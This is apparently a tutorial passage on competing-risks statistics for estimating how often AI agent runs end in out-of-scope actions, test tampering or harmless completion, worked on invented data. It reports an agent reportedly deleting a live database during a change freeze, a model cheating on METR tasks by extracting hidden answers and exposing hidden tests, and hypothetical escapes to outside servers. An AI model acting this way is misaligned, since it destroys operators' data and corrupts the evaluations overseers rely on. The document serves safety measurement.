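For someone building a competing-risks model of agent runs, the databases are most useful when choosing which endings to code, because they may include some that a test suite left out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker uses hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent. The registry holds 92 failures that had no attacker, including one in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

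## Estimating which event comes first, and by when

An analyst with a table of first events can estimate hazards and cumulative incidences by counting. The standard method is the Aalen–Johansen estimator of 1978.

Suppose the operator of the bug-fixing agent logs a second batch of 1,000 runs, also invented, in which some runs drop out of view early. The operator divides the budget into three equal blocks of steps and sorts the first events into three types. Type A is an out-of-scope action, type B is test tampering, and type C is a harmless end, which means a completed task or a safe stop. (These letters are unrelated to Bouke's step codes, where A stood for a blocked attempt.)

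| Block | At risk | A | B | C | Event-free at end of block | Censored at end of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 230 | 700 | 100 |
| 2 | 600 | 24 | 36 | 180 | 360 | 60 |
| 3 | 300 | 15 | 15 | 120 | 150 | 150 (budget reached) |

We assume for now that the 160 early dropouts happened for reasons unrelated to what the agents were doing, such as a scheduled server shutdown. If a monitor had stopped those runs because of the agents' behavior, the estimates below would be biased.

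### The calculation, block by block

Each hazard is the number of events of one type divided by the number of runs at risk. The hazard of an out-of-scope action is 20/1,000 (2%) in block 1, 24/600 (4%) in block 2, and 15/300 (5%) in block 3. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (Shen and Chen, 2025) shows that these fractions are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the hazards that make the observed data most probable.

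The next step is to calculate event-free survival. In block 1, 300 of 1,000 runs had an event of some type, so 70% had none. In block 2, 240 of 600 runs had an event, so 60% had none. In block 3, 50% had none.

S(1) = 0.70

S(2) = 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

S(3) = 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.21

The last step multiplies each hazard by the event-free survival just before its block, and adds up the results:

F_A = 1 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.069

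F_B = 1 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.06 + 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.113

F_C = 1 × 0.23 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.608

The first event is going out of scope in 6.9% of runs, tampering with the tests in 11.3% and ending harmlessly in 60.8%. The other 21% are still going when the budget runs out.

The same calculation in whole runs shows how the estimator accounts for censored runs. After block 1, 700 runs were still going, but the operator could watch only 600 of them, and 4% of those went out of scope. The estimator applies that 4% to all 700, which gives 28 runs instead of the 24 in the log. By block 3, it estimates that 420 runs are still going, and 5% of them is 21, instead of the 15 in the log. Adding the 20 from block 1 gives 69 out-of-scope runs per 1,000.

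Simpler methods give wrong estimates. Dividing the 59 logged out-of-scope actions by 1,000 gives 5.9%, which is too low because it treats the 160 dropouts as if they had stayed safe to the end. Excluding the dropouts gives 59/840, or 7.0%, which is about right only by coincidence. The same method gives wrong figures for test tampering (12.0%) and harmless ends (63.1%), because it discards the evidence that every dropout went at least one block without an event.

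SurPyval's *Competing Risks Analysis*, the manual of a statistical software package, warns of two mistakes in the last step. One is to multiply the hazard by the survival after the block instead of before it. This removes runs before they are counted, and would give 4.1% for out-of-scope actions. The other is to combine these hazards with an exponential formula for survival, which applies to continuous time. In the invented data, the three incidences and the event-free share would then total about 115%.

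The estimated hazard also depends on when runs are censored within a block. The 100 runs censored at the end of block 1 count as at risk throughout it. If they had been censored at the start, the block's hazard would be 20/900, or 2.2%. An analyst with one row per step can avoid most of this ambiguity by using steps instead of blocks.

If 6.9% of runs go out of scope first, the other 93.1% include the runs that tampered with their tests, so they did not all end well. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains, for patients, that one minus the cumulative incidence of one event is not the probability of surviving every event.

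### What happens if rival events count as censoring

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the usual tool when only one type of event exists. It multiplies together the probabilities of getting through each block, and one minus the result is the probability of the event. An analyst interested only in out-of-scope actions might use it here and file test tampering and harmless ends under censoring:

1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.106

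The estimate is 10.6% instead of 6.9%, so an operator who starts another 1,000 runs under the same conditions would expect 106 out-of-scope runs and get about 69.

The 10.6% is the share of runs that would go out of scope if nothing else could end a run, and if the runs that would otherwise have ended had the same out-of-scope hazard as the others. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan–Meier figure as the risk "as if nothing else could happen before". For an agent, this would mean that a run which fixed its bug in block 1 kept working through blocks 2 and 3 with nothing left to fix, which no operator is going to arrange, and that it was as likely to break into a server as a run still stuck on the bug.

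Doing the same for the other two types gives 15.2% for tampering and 67.7% for harmless ends. The three then total 93%, although only 79% of runs had any event. In a SurPyval example with six units and two causes of failure, the Kaplan–Meier failure probabilities for the two causes are 100% and 60%, which total 160%. The Aalen–Johansen estimates for the same units are 7/12 and 5/12, which total 100%.

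The size of the error follows a rule. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett prove it in *Competing Risks: Impact on Risk Estimation and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Take all the units that would have the event by a given time if nothing else could happen to them. The proportion by which the Kaplan–Meier figure is inflated equals the share of those units that have a rival event first. In the invented data this is (10.6 − 6.9)/10.6, or 35%. (The proof imagines a hidden time for each event, the assumption that Prentice and colleagues dropped, and the Kaplan–Meier figure matches it only if those times are independent.)

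The error is therefore largest where rival events are common. Jeanselme and colleagues worry about groups of patients, but the same would apply to groups of tasks. An agent finishes easy tasks quickly, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate overstates the risk of easy tasks more than that of hard ones, and an operator who relied on it could monitor the wrong tasks.

Researchers often make this mistake. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of 50 medical papers in which 70% had competing risks, and more than half of those handled them inadequately. In another review of 100 publications, nearly half used Kaplan–Meier despite competing risks, and a third of these overestimated the risk by more than 10%. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when rival events are at least as numerous as the event of interest, or when they make up more than 10%. Agent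 runs will usually meet both criteria easily. In the invented batch, 631 runs had a rival event and 59 went out of scope.

Treating rival events as censoring is still the correct way to estimate a single hazard, according to SurPyval, because a run that has finished its task leaves the risk set. The 2%, 4% and 5% hazards above are the same either way. The error comes from converting those hazards into a probability without the survival term that includes the other events.

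### One model with three time horizons

A case from June 2026 shows how much an estimate can depend on how a rival outcome is treated. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

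METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The figures differ only in how the cheating is treated.

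METR relates success to task length, not to time within a run, so its estimates aren't Aalen–Johansen estimates. But the same choice about how to count cheating arises in the invented data, where the cheating is test tampering, and the results fall in the same order as METR's. The share of runs that end harmlessly within the budget is 60.8% if tampering counts as a separate, bad ending, 65.3% if the analyst censors runs at the moment of tampering, and 72.1% if tampering counts as harmless.

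Someone deciding whether to give the model a day's work should prefer the first treatment, because a faked result is no use to them. That treatment probably understates what the model could do without cheating, since it may have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on similar attempts where it didn't cheat. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. The suite had few long tasks to begin with, and The Decoder reports that only 5 of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

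METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure may partly reflect the instructions.

### Constant hazards and the largest budget

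If the hazards are the same at every step, there is a shortcut. Write e for the hazard of an out-of-scope action and h for the total hazard of all endings, including e. The terms in the sum for cumulative incidence are then e, (1 − h)e, (1 − h)²e and so on, and over a budget of K steps they add up to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The bracketed term is the probability that the run has ended in any way by step K, and e/h is the share of endings that are out-of-scope actions. As the budget grows, this probability approaches one, so F approaches e/h.

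This explains why the two agents that Bouke compares had such different risks over ten attempts. The risk was 9.1% for the agent with both hazards at 0.01 and 44.6% for the agent with both at 0.10. Both risks approach 50% as the number of attempts grows, but the first agent would need about 110 attempts to reach 44.6%.

If a task is impossible, a run can end only in an escape, a safe stop or a halt by a monitor. Without a monitor, half of all runs eventually escape if safe stops have the same hazard as escapes, and all of them do if the agent never stops safely, however small e is. Bouke concludes that an impossible task makes escape certain only when both safe stopping and termination are absent. Making an agent more likely to stop safely therefore lowers the eventual risk even if e stays the same. A smaller budget lowers the risk within that budget but doesn't change the limit.

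An operator can also use the formula in reverse, to find the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε. If ε is at least e/h, no budget is too large, because the risk never exceeds e/h. Otherwise the answer is

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

For Bouke's slower agent and a tolerance of 5%, this is ln(0.9)/ln(0.98) = 5.2, so the operator can allow five attempts. The operator can't allow the faster agent any attempts, because the first alone carries a 10% risk.

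These formulas rely on the assumption that hazards are constant, which we can test on the invented data. The 1,000 runs were at risk for 1,000 + 600 + 300 = 1,900 run-blocks (one run-block is one run at risk for one block). They had 59 out-of-scope actions and 690 events in all, so e = 59/1,900 = 0.031 and h = 690/1,900 = 0.363 per block. The constant-hazard formula puts the risk of an out-of-scope action over three blocks at 6.3%, compared with 6.9% from the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which doesn't assume constant hazards. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019), which plans a study of side effects in drug trials, uses both estimators.

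Even a gap of 0.6 points can matter to an operator who will tolerate a 5% risk. By the end of block 2, the constant-hazard formula gives 5.1%, so the operator would allow only one block. Aalen–Johansen gives 0.02 + 0.028 = 0.048, or 4.8%, so the operator would allow two. The constant-hazard figure is too high early on because the formula spreads the out-of-scope actions evenly, whereas the actual hazard rises from 2% to 5%.

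When hazards change, Bouke replaces the formula with the full sum, and the limit is the last step at which that sum is within the tolerance. The two-block answer still comes from agents that had a three-block budget, so the earlier warning about changing the budget applies.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Another 1,000 runs of the same agent would not give exactly 6.9%. Dobler and Pauly (2014), in *How to Bootstrap Aalen-Johansen Processes for Competing Risks?*, give a formula for how much the estimate varies in large samples. With the logged counts put in, the variance of F_A at the end of block 3 is approximately the sum, over the blocks u, of

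{ [1 − F_o(u−1) − F_A(3)]² × d_A(u) + [F_A(u−1) − F_A(3)]² × d_o(u) } / n(u)²

Here n(u) is the number of runs at risk in block u, d_A(u) is the number of out-of-scope actions, d_o(u) is the number of other events, and F_o is the combined cumulative incidence of those other events. The second term is needed because, if more runs than expected end harmlessly by chance, fewer remain that can go out of scope later.

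For the invented data, the sum is 0.0000756. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.87 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5.2% to 8.6%. Dividing by n(u)² gives more weight to events in small risk sets. Block 3 has a quarter of the out-of-scope actions but contributes over a third of the variance.

This calculation treats the 1,000 runs as independent, but they probably aren't, because runs of the same task share its difficulties. Suppose the batch consists of 20 runs of each of 50 tasks. If all 20 runs of a task ended the same way, the batch would hold only as much information as 50 runs. The standard error would be about 3.9 points, and the interval would stretch from zero to nearly 15%. Real batches fall between this case and full independence.

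Medical researchers have the same problem with patients from one hospital. *Nonparametric Analysis of Nonhomogeneous Multi-State Processes based on Clustered Observations* (Bakoyannis, 2019) analyzes a breast cancer trial with 2,793 patients in only 15 hospitals. It proves that the Aalen–Johansen estimate still approaches the right value as the number of clusters (here, hospitals) grows, but that its usual standard errors are invalid. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored the clusters gave standard errors that were far too small.

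One remedy he justifies is to resample whole clusters. For the agent, the analyst would

1. draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all
2. take all the runs of each task drawn, repeating them if the task came up more than once
3. recalculate the Aalen–Johansen estimate from this new batch
4. repeat this a thousand times or more, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates.

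Bouke recommends the same for agent logs, where a group of agents that work together can also be a cluster. The recalculation in step 3 matters because a quicker method generally gives the wrong variance, as Dobler and Pauly found. That method breaks the estimate into a sum of separate contributions and resamples those.

Bakoyannis also distinguishes an average over runs from an average over tasks, and gives an estimator for each. If one troublesome task accounted for 400 of the 1,000 runs, it would make up 40% of the average over runs but only 2% of the average over tasks. An operator whose future work will have the same mix of runs needs the average over runs. The average over tasks is probably more sensible for an evaluation in which somebody chose to run that task more often.

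### Events that have never happened

Resampling fails for an event that nobody has seen. If no run in the batch copied the agent's own software to an outside server, no resampled batch contains such a run either, so both ends of the interval are zero.

Even if an event never appears in the logs, we can estimate an upper limit on its hazard. If the event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing nothing is close to ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. With no events in 1,900 run-blocks, the upper limit on the hazard is therefore about 3/1,900, or 0.16% per block, at 95% confidence.

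The risk per run is again the sum, over the blocks, of the hazard in each block times the event-free survival before it: 0.16% × (1 + 0.70 + 0.42) = 0.33%. This assumes that the unseen event has the same hazard in every block. If it can happen only in block 3, where the operator watched 300 runs, the hazard there could be as high as 3/300 and the risk per run as high as 0.42%. So an operator who has seen none of these events still can't rule out 30 or 40 of them in the next 10,000 runs.

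The limit is much weaker if the event depends mostly on the task. Fifty tasks without an incident would then show only that fewer than 3/50, or 6%, of tasks trigger it.

Very small risks take too many runs to test directly. Showing that a hazard is below 1 in 10,000, for example, takes about 30,000 run-blocks without an event. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that for any fixed scoring rule and maximum test size, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result isn't informative, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge that also flags borderline cases raises the measured rate and can make it large enough to test, but the result then applies to a broader kind of event.

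Published zeros often can't be used in this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count different things when they report such results. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times, and Google counted challenges, treating one as solved if any of its 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A 0% reported without a denominator may not mean zero events, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

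To estimate when an agent might complete a dangerous task with several stages, an evaluator needs to know how much progress each failure erases, as well as how many tests the agent has failed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four stages, each tested ten times without a success. It calculates how many attempts, each a single try at one stage, the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each stage it has passed.

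Their result also requires the success probabilities from the tests to be upper limits at every point in deployment, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages in 10% of fresh tests. If the attempts are independent, it passes both stages in one attempt at each 1% of the time. But if all the successes come from the 10% of runs in which the agent finds a trick that works on both stages, it passes both 10% of the time. Testing each stage separately from a fresh start can't distinguish these two cases.

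## Predicting for a particular run while it is under way

The 6.9% risk of an out-of-scope action is an average over the 1,000 runs in the invented batch. An operator watching one run usually knows more about it, for example that the task is hard or that the agent has already made five errors. Statisticians call facts like these covariates and use regression models to estimate how much each one changes the hazards.

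### A hazard model for each event type

The usual choice is the proportional hazards model, which David Cox published in 1972. For event type k and a run with covariates x, the model is

h_k(t | x) = h_k0(t) × exp(β_k·x)

The baseline hazard h_k0(t) is the hazard for a run whose covariates are all zero, and it can change over time in any way. The factor exp(β_k·x) multiplies it by the same amount at every moment, which is why the hazards are called "proportional". Suppose x is 1 for a hard task and 0 for an ordinary one. If exp(β_C) is 0.5, a hard task halves the hazard of a harmless end at every step. Each event type has its own coefficients, because a feature that slows an agent down may not make it more likely to tamper with tests.

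Cox designed his model for continuous time, in which two events almost never coincide. The multinomial logit is better suited to a log with one row per step. It gives each step several possible outcomes, one for each event type and one for "no event":

h_k(t | x) = exp(α_k(t) + β_k·x) / [1 + Σ_m exp(α_m(t) + β_m·x)]

The sum runs over all event types m, the 1 in the denominator stands for "no event", and α_k(t) sets the baseline for type k at step t. *TRACER* (Ries and Seth, 2025) uses this form inside a neural network for hospital data. This form keeps the total hazard at each step below one, which separate Cox models don't guarantee. Standard software can fit the model to the table of steps, with the event code as the outcome. A smooth curve for α_k(t) usually works better than 200 separate values per event type.

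With either model, the analyst puts the fitted hazards for a given x into the earlier formulas for event-free survival and cumulative incidence.

Suppose the invented batch consisted of ordinary tasks, and that harder tasks halve the hazard of a harmless end in every block but leave the other two hazards alone. The harmless-end hazards are then 11.5%, 15% and 20%. Event-free survival is 0.815 after block 1 and 0.611 after block 2, instead of 0.70 and 0.42, so

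F_A = 1 × 0.02 + 0.815 × 0.04 + 0.611 × 0.05 = 0.083

The risk of an out-of-scope action rises from 6.9% to 8.3% because the agent keeps working for longer, although it is no more likely to take such an action in any given block. The risk of test tampering rises from 11.3% to 12.9% for the same reason.

A covariate can also raise an event's hazard while lowering its probability. Suppose a newer model has a 10% higher hazard of going out of scope but a 50% higher hazard of ending harmlessly. Its risk of going out of scope within the budget is lower, at 6.2%, because more of its runs end harmlessly first. The analyst therefore needs a hazard model for every type of event, even to predict just one.

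In a multinomial logit, exp(β_k) multiplies the odds of the event (h_k divided by the probability of no event), and these odds can differ between tasks even when the hazard h_k is the same. In block 1, the odds of out-of-scope actions are 0.02/0.70 on ordinary tasks and 0.02/0.815 on hard ones. A multinomial logit fitted to that block would therefore put the odds 14% lower on hard tasks, although the hazard is 2% on both. The difference is this large because the blocks are coarse. With one row per step, nearly every row is "no event" and the difference shrinks to less than 1%.

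### The Fine–Gray model

Many researchers would like to read from one coefficient whether a covariate raises or lowers an event's cumulative incidence. According to *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, Fine and Gray developed their model because a higher cause-specific hazard doesn't always mean a higher probability of the event.

They replaced the cause-specific hazard with the subdistribution hazard. In discrete time, this is the probability that event k happens now, among all runs that haven't had event k, including those that have already ended in some other way:

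λ_k(t) = [F_k(t) − F_k(t−1)] / [1 − F_k(t−1)]

A run that completed its task in block 1 therefore stays in the risk set for out-of-scope actions. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes such a subject as having an infinite time to the main event. On the ordinary invented tasks, the subdistribution hazard in block 2 is 0.028/0.98, or 2.9%, while the cause-specific hazard is 4%.

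Fine and Gray then assumed that covariates multiply this new hazard by a constant factor:

λ_k(t | x) = λ_k0(t) × exp(γ_k·x)

In continuous time it follows that

1 − F_k(t | x) = [1 − F_k0(t)]^exp(γ_k·x)

where F_k0 is the incidence when all the covariates are zero. A positive γ_k thus always means a higher incidence. *High-Dimensional Variable Selection and Prediction under Competing Risks* (2017) points out another convenience, which is that the analyst doesn't have to model the other event types.

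Censoring makes the model harder to fit. A run that completed its task in block 1 stays in the risk set, but nobody knows whether the operator would have lost track of it in block 2 if it had kept going. According to *Multiple imputation of missing covariates when using the Fine-Gray model* (2024), analysts usually handle this with weights based on the probability of censoring.

The table compares hard tasks with ordinary ones in the invented example. The Fine–Gray ratios assume equal numbers of hard and ordinary runs and no early dropouts.

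| First event | Cause-specific hazard ratio | Fine–Gray ratio | Incidence, ordinary | Incidence, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: out-of-scope action | 1.00 | 1.21 | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| B: test tampering | 1.00 | 1.15 | 11.3% | 12.9% |
| C: harmless end | 0.50 | 0.51 | 60.8% | 36.0% |

An engineer who wants to know whether hard tasks make the agent more prone to going out of scope needs the 1.00. The 1.21 means that more of these runs go out of scope before the budget ends, and someone who mistook it for a change in the agent's behavior might waste time looking for the cause.

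The 1.21 is also an average across blocks. The true subdistribution ratio is 1.00 in block 1, 1.16 in block 2 and 1.46 in block 3, because hard runs last longer and this has had little time to affect the ratio in block 1. The Fine–Gray model uses a single ratio, so it would put the risk by the end of block 1 at 2.2% for hard tasks and 1.8% for ordinary ones, but the true risk is 2.0% for both. Its predictions for the end of block 3 are about right.

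*Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026) simulates heart-disease trials and finds that Cox and Fine–Gray estimates diverge more as the competing event becomes more common. Agent logs are an extreme case, since among the invented runs, the number with a competing event was ten times the number that went out of scope.

Statisticians disagree about when to use cause-specific Cox models and when to use Fine–Gray. Ries and Seth object that cause-specific Cox models treat competing events as uninformative censoring, and *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* recounts the same objection. This is the weakest part of the case for Fine–Gray, because the censoring gives the right hazard. As in the Kaplan–Meier example, the error arises only when the analyst turns that hazard into a probability without using the hazards of the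 competing events.

The better argument for Fine–Gray is that it predicts incidence directly. *High-Dimensional Survival Analysis* (2022) favors the subdistribution hazard for prediction for this reason. *Stepwise Fine and Gray* (2025), which extends the model for comatose patients after cardiac arrest, calls the subdistribution hazard uninterpretable but attributes the model's popularity to its simple link with incidence. *Dynamic Prediction of Competing Risk Events using Landmark Sub-distribution Hazard Model* (2019) treats the hazard as an intermediate quantity that a forecaster never needs to interpret.

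Separate Fine–Gray models for each type of event can also predict incidences that total more than 100%. Suppose a feature had a ratio of 2 for both test tampering and harmless ends and a ratio of 1 for out-of-scope actions. Adding that feature to the ordinary invented tasks would give predicted incidences of 21.3% for test tampering, 84.6% for harmless ends and 6.9% for out-of-scope actions, which total 113%. Incidences calculated from cause-specific hazards and event-free survival can't exceed 100% in total, as long as the total hazard at each step stays below one.

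*Antihypertensive medication classes and risk of incident dementia in primary care patients* uses cause-specific models partly because it studies causes, not prediction, and partly because a Fine–Gray model needs covariate values for subjects who have already had a competing event. The second reason matters more for agents, since a run that ended at step 40 has no error count at step 90. Cause-specific models are the better default for agent logs because an operator usually wants forecasts for every event type and wants to update them during the run.

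### Covariates that the run itself produces

Task difficulty is fixed before the run starts, but errors so far, context length (the amount of text the model is currently working from) and drift from the original topic exist only during the run and change as it goes on.

Estimating a hazard from these values is straightforward. Each row of the log holds the values just before a step, and the model relates them to what happened at that step. A row must not include anything the step itself caused. For example, if an agent's forbidden write triggers an error message, the error belongs in the next row, because otherwise the model would use a consequence of the write to predict it.

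Forecasting is harder because a forecast for block 3, made at the end of block 1, depends on how many errors the agent will make in block 2, which nobody knows yet. Old logs contain the later error counts, but using them or the total for the whole run leaks the outcome into the forecast, because a run can have an error count at step 150 only if it was still going then.

Suppose every agent makes one error per ten steps and errors have no effect on whether a run goes out of scope. A run that goes out of scope at step 50 has five errors, while one that is still going at step 200 has twenty. An analyst who used total errors as a covariate would conclude that errors make out-of-scope actions less likely. The model would appear to forecast finished runs very well, but it would be useless for a live run because the run's total errors are not yet known.

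### Landmarking

Landmarking avoids the leak by fixing the moment at which the forecast is made. The analyst

1. picks a prediction time s, the landmark
2. keeps only the runs that are event-free and still under observation at s
3. records each covariate as it stood at s and ignores later values
4. models the events after s.

Without covariates, the forecast for a run that is event-free at s is

F_k(t | event-free at s) = [F_k(t) − F_k(s)] / S(s)

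For an invented run that has just finished block 1, the probability of an out-of-scope action by the end of block 3 is (0.069 − 0.020)/0.70, or 7%. For test tampering it is (0.113 − 0.050)/0.70, or 9%. After a third of the budget, the risk of tampering has fallen from 11.3% to 9%, but the risk of an out-of-scope action is no lower than at the start, because its hazard is higher in the later blocks.

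Covariates make the forecast specific to the run. Suppose we split the 600 invented runs at risk in block 2 by how many errors the agent made in block 1.

| Errors in block 1 | At risk, block 2 | A | B | C | At risk, block 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 150 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 80 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Fewer than three | 450 | 12 | 21 | 157 | 220 | 7 | 9 | 104 |

In the group with more errors, 100 of the 150 runs were event-free at the end of block 2, so the risk of an out-of-scope action is 12/150 + (100/150) × (8/80), or 14.7%. In the other group, the risk is 4.5%. An operator could reasonably use this difference to decide which runs a person should watch. The difference doesn't show that errors cause out-of-scope actions, since a difficult task could produce both.

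The forecast made at the end of block 1 becomes outdated as the run continues, so the analyst sets further landmarks, perhaps every ten steps, and makes a new forecast at each. Later landmarks have fewer runs and events, and forecasts from separately fitted models can jump from one landmark to the next. *Landmark Proportional Subdistribution Hazards Models for Dynamic Prediction of Cumulative Incidence Functions* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) combines the landmarks in one "supermodel". It uses the Fine–Gray model, which works here because each covariate is fixed at its landmark value, so the model needs no new values for runs that have ended.

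### A study of drift in conversations

*Time-To-Inconsistency* is the most detailed attempt to predict a language model's failure from changing covariates. It put a benchmark of 700 questions in 39 subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When a model answered correctly, it received up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagrees. The predicted event was the first wrong answer, and the data consisted of 36,951 turns.

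The main covariates measure drift. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the distance between the lists for consecutive prompts, and cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far.

The study fitted three kinds of survival model: a Cox model with drift updated every round, a random survival forest (which averages many decision trees), and accelerated failure time models, in which covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. The accelerated failure time models had the best accuracy scores.

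Abrupt drift was associated with much faster failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio in the Cox model was about 4.7, and the expected time to failure in the accelerated failure time model was about 0.15 times as long. But because the prompts came from eight fixed templates, this result probably reflects the particular order of the challenges as much as any general effect of changing the subject.

Cumulative drift appeared to protect the models, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The paper suggests that models adapt to a shifting conversation, and it cites agreement between the Cox and accelerated failure time results as evidence that the effect is real. But the Cox model compares conversations in the same round using drift up to that round, which is legitimate, whereas the accelerated failure time model uses summaries of each conversation, and the paper doesn't specify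 when it measured them.

If the summaries stop at the failure, cumulative drift has the same flaw as the total error count, because longer conversations accumulate more drift. If they always cover all eight rounds, they include prompts from after the failure, which a live forecaster wouldn't have seen. The total of 36,951 turns isn't a multiple of eight or nine, so the conversations weren't all the same length, which makes the first possibility somewhat more likely.

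The accuracy scores also look suspicious. In round eight, one accelerated failure time model had a mean squared error of 0.000, meaning it predicted almost perfectly which conversations had failed by then. Either the summaries leaked the outcome or something went wrong in scoring the conversations that never failed.

The risk groups have the same timing problem. The text defines the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift and reports a median survival of 4.2 rounds for it, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. It doesn't state when drift was measured, so the groups may depend on rounds after the prediction time. The definition also contradicts the finding that cumulative drift is protective. The medians differ between survival models, which couldn't happen if drift alone defined the groups, so the researchers may instead have grouped conversations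 by predicted risk.

The paper also tests a monitor that raises an alarm when the probability of failure in the next two rounds, 1 − S(t+2)/S(t), passes a threshold. It flagged 76% of the 88 failing conversations before they failed, with a median warning of two rounds, and falsely flagged 19% of the 52 that never failed. A simple threshold on drift flagged 62% of the failing conversations and 32% of the others. The formula is sound for a live forecast, but the results show live performance only if S was computed from information available at round t. It is also hard to explain why there are only 140 test conversations. The data has 36,951 turns, with at most nine per conversation, so the fifth that the paper says it used for testing should contain more than 800 conversations.

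As the paper acknowledges, it treats every wrong answer as the same event, whether the model gave in to pressure or misread the question.

### The delayed-gratification studies

The two studies by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung have a cleaner design but can't be used to update a forecast during a run. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or takes one marshmallow and ends the run. If it waits until the end, it gets two. The researchers varied whether the agent could see what others chose, the age and appetite in its assigned persona, and whether self-questioning before a decision was required or optional.

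Both studies fit a discrete-time logit, which is the multinomial logit with a single event type:

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + β·x

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* covers 84,540 runs across eight model families, and 14,025 of those runs ended in an early claim. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* covers 19,200 runs of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

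| Comparison | Odds ratio, eight families | Odds ratio, Gemini only |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona vs adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior persona vs adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Required vs optional self-questioning | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Isolated vs able to see others | 0.99 | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 8.65 would raise a hazard of 1% to 8% and a hazard of 20% to 68%, so the hazard becomes less than 8.65 times as high.

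Isolation reduced early claims in the Gemini study but had no detectable effect across the eight families. The pooled regression gives all the families a single odds ratio for isolation, so opposite effects in different families could cancel out. It also gives every family the same pattern of risk over time, shifted up or down, although the families showed three distinct patterns. An operator forecasting for one model should fit the isolation effect and the risk pattern separately for that model.

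All the covariates in these regressions are fixed before the run begins, so they leak no information from later in the run. But two runs under the same conditions get the same forecast at step 10, even if one agent has just watched five others eat. The Gemini study recorded what agents saw and how many questions they asked but left both out of the hazard model, and it acknowledges that this limits its conclusions about social influence.

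Both studies model one event type, the early claim, but data from the larger study suggest that modeling separate types could be useful. A language model sorted 13,780 of the agents' final explanations into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a human check. Agents that could see others cited the others' behavior in 5.0% of early claims, and isolated agents never did. Isolated agents cited fatigue in 13.4% of claims, compared with 7.7% for agents that could see others. So a covariate with almost no effect on the total hazard may still change the hazards of particular event types, although an agent's stated reason may not be the real one.

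### Neural networks and the number of events

With Cox models and logits, the analyst has to choose the covariates and decide how they combine. Neural networks can learn this from the raw history. DeepHit, from 2018, was an early neural network for competing risks. It takes one snapshot of a patient and outputs a probability for every combination of event type and time interval, without assuming proportional hazards. Dynamic-DeepHit, from 2020, added a network that reads a series of measurements in order.

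Ries and Seth's TRACER uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to look for patterns across time and between covariates. A separate small network for each event type then produces scores, and the multinomial formula turns them into hazards. Ries and Seth tested TRACER only on medical data. An agent's log has a similar structure, with many measurements at each step and several possible endings.

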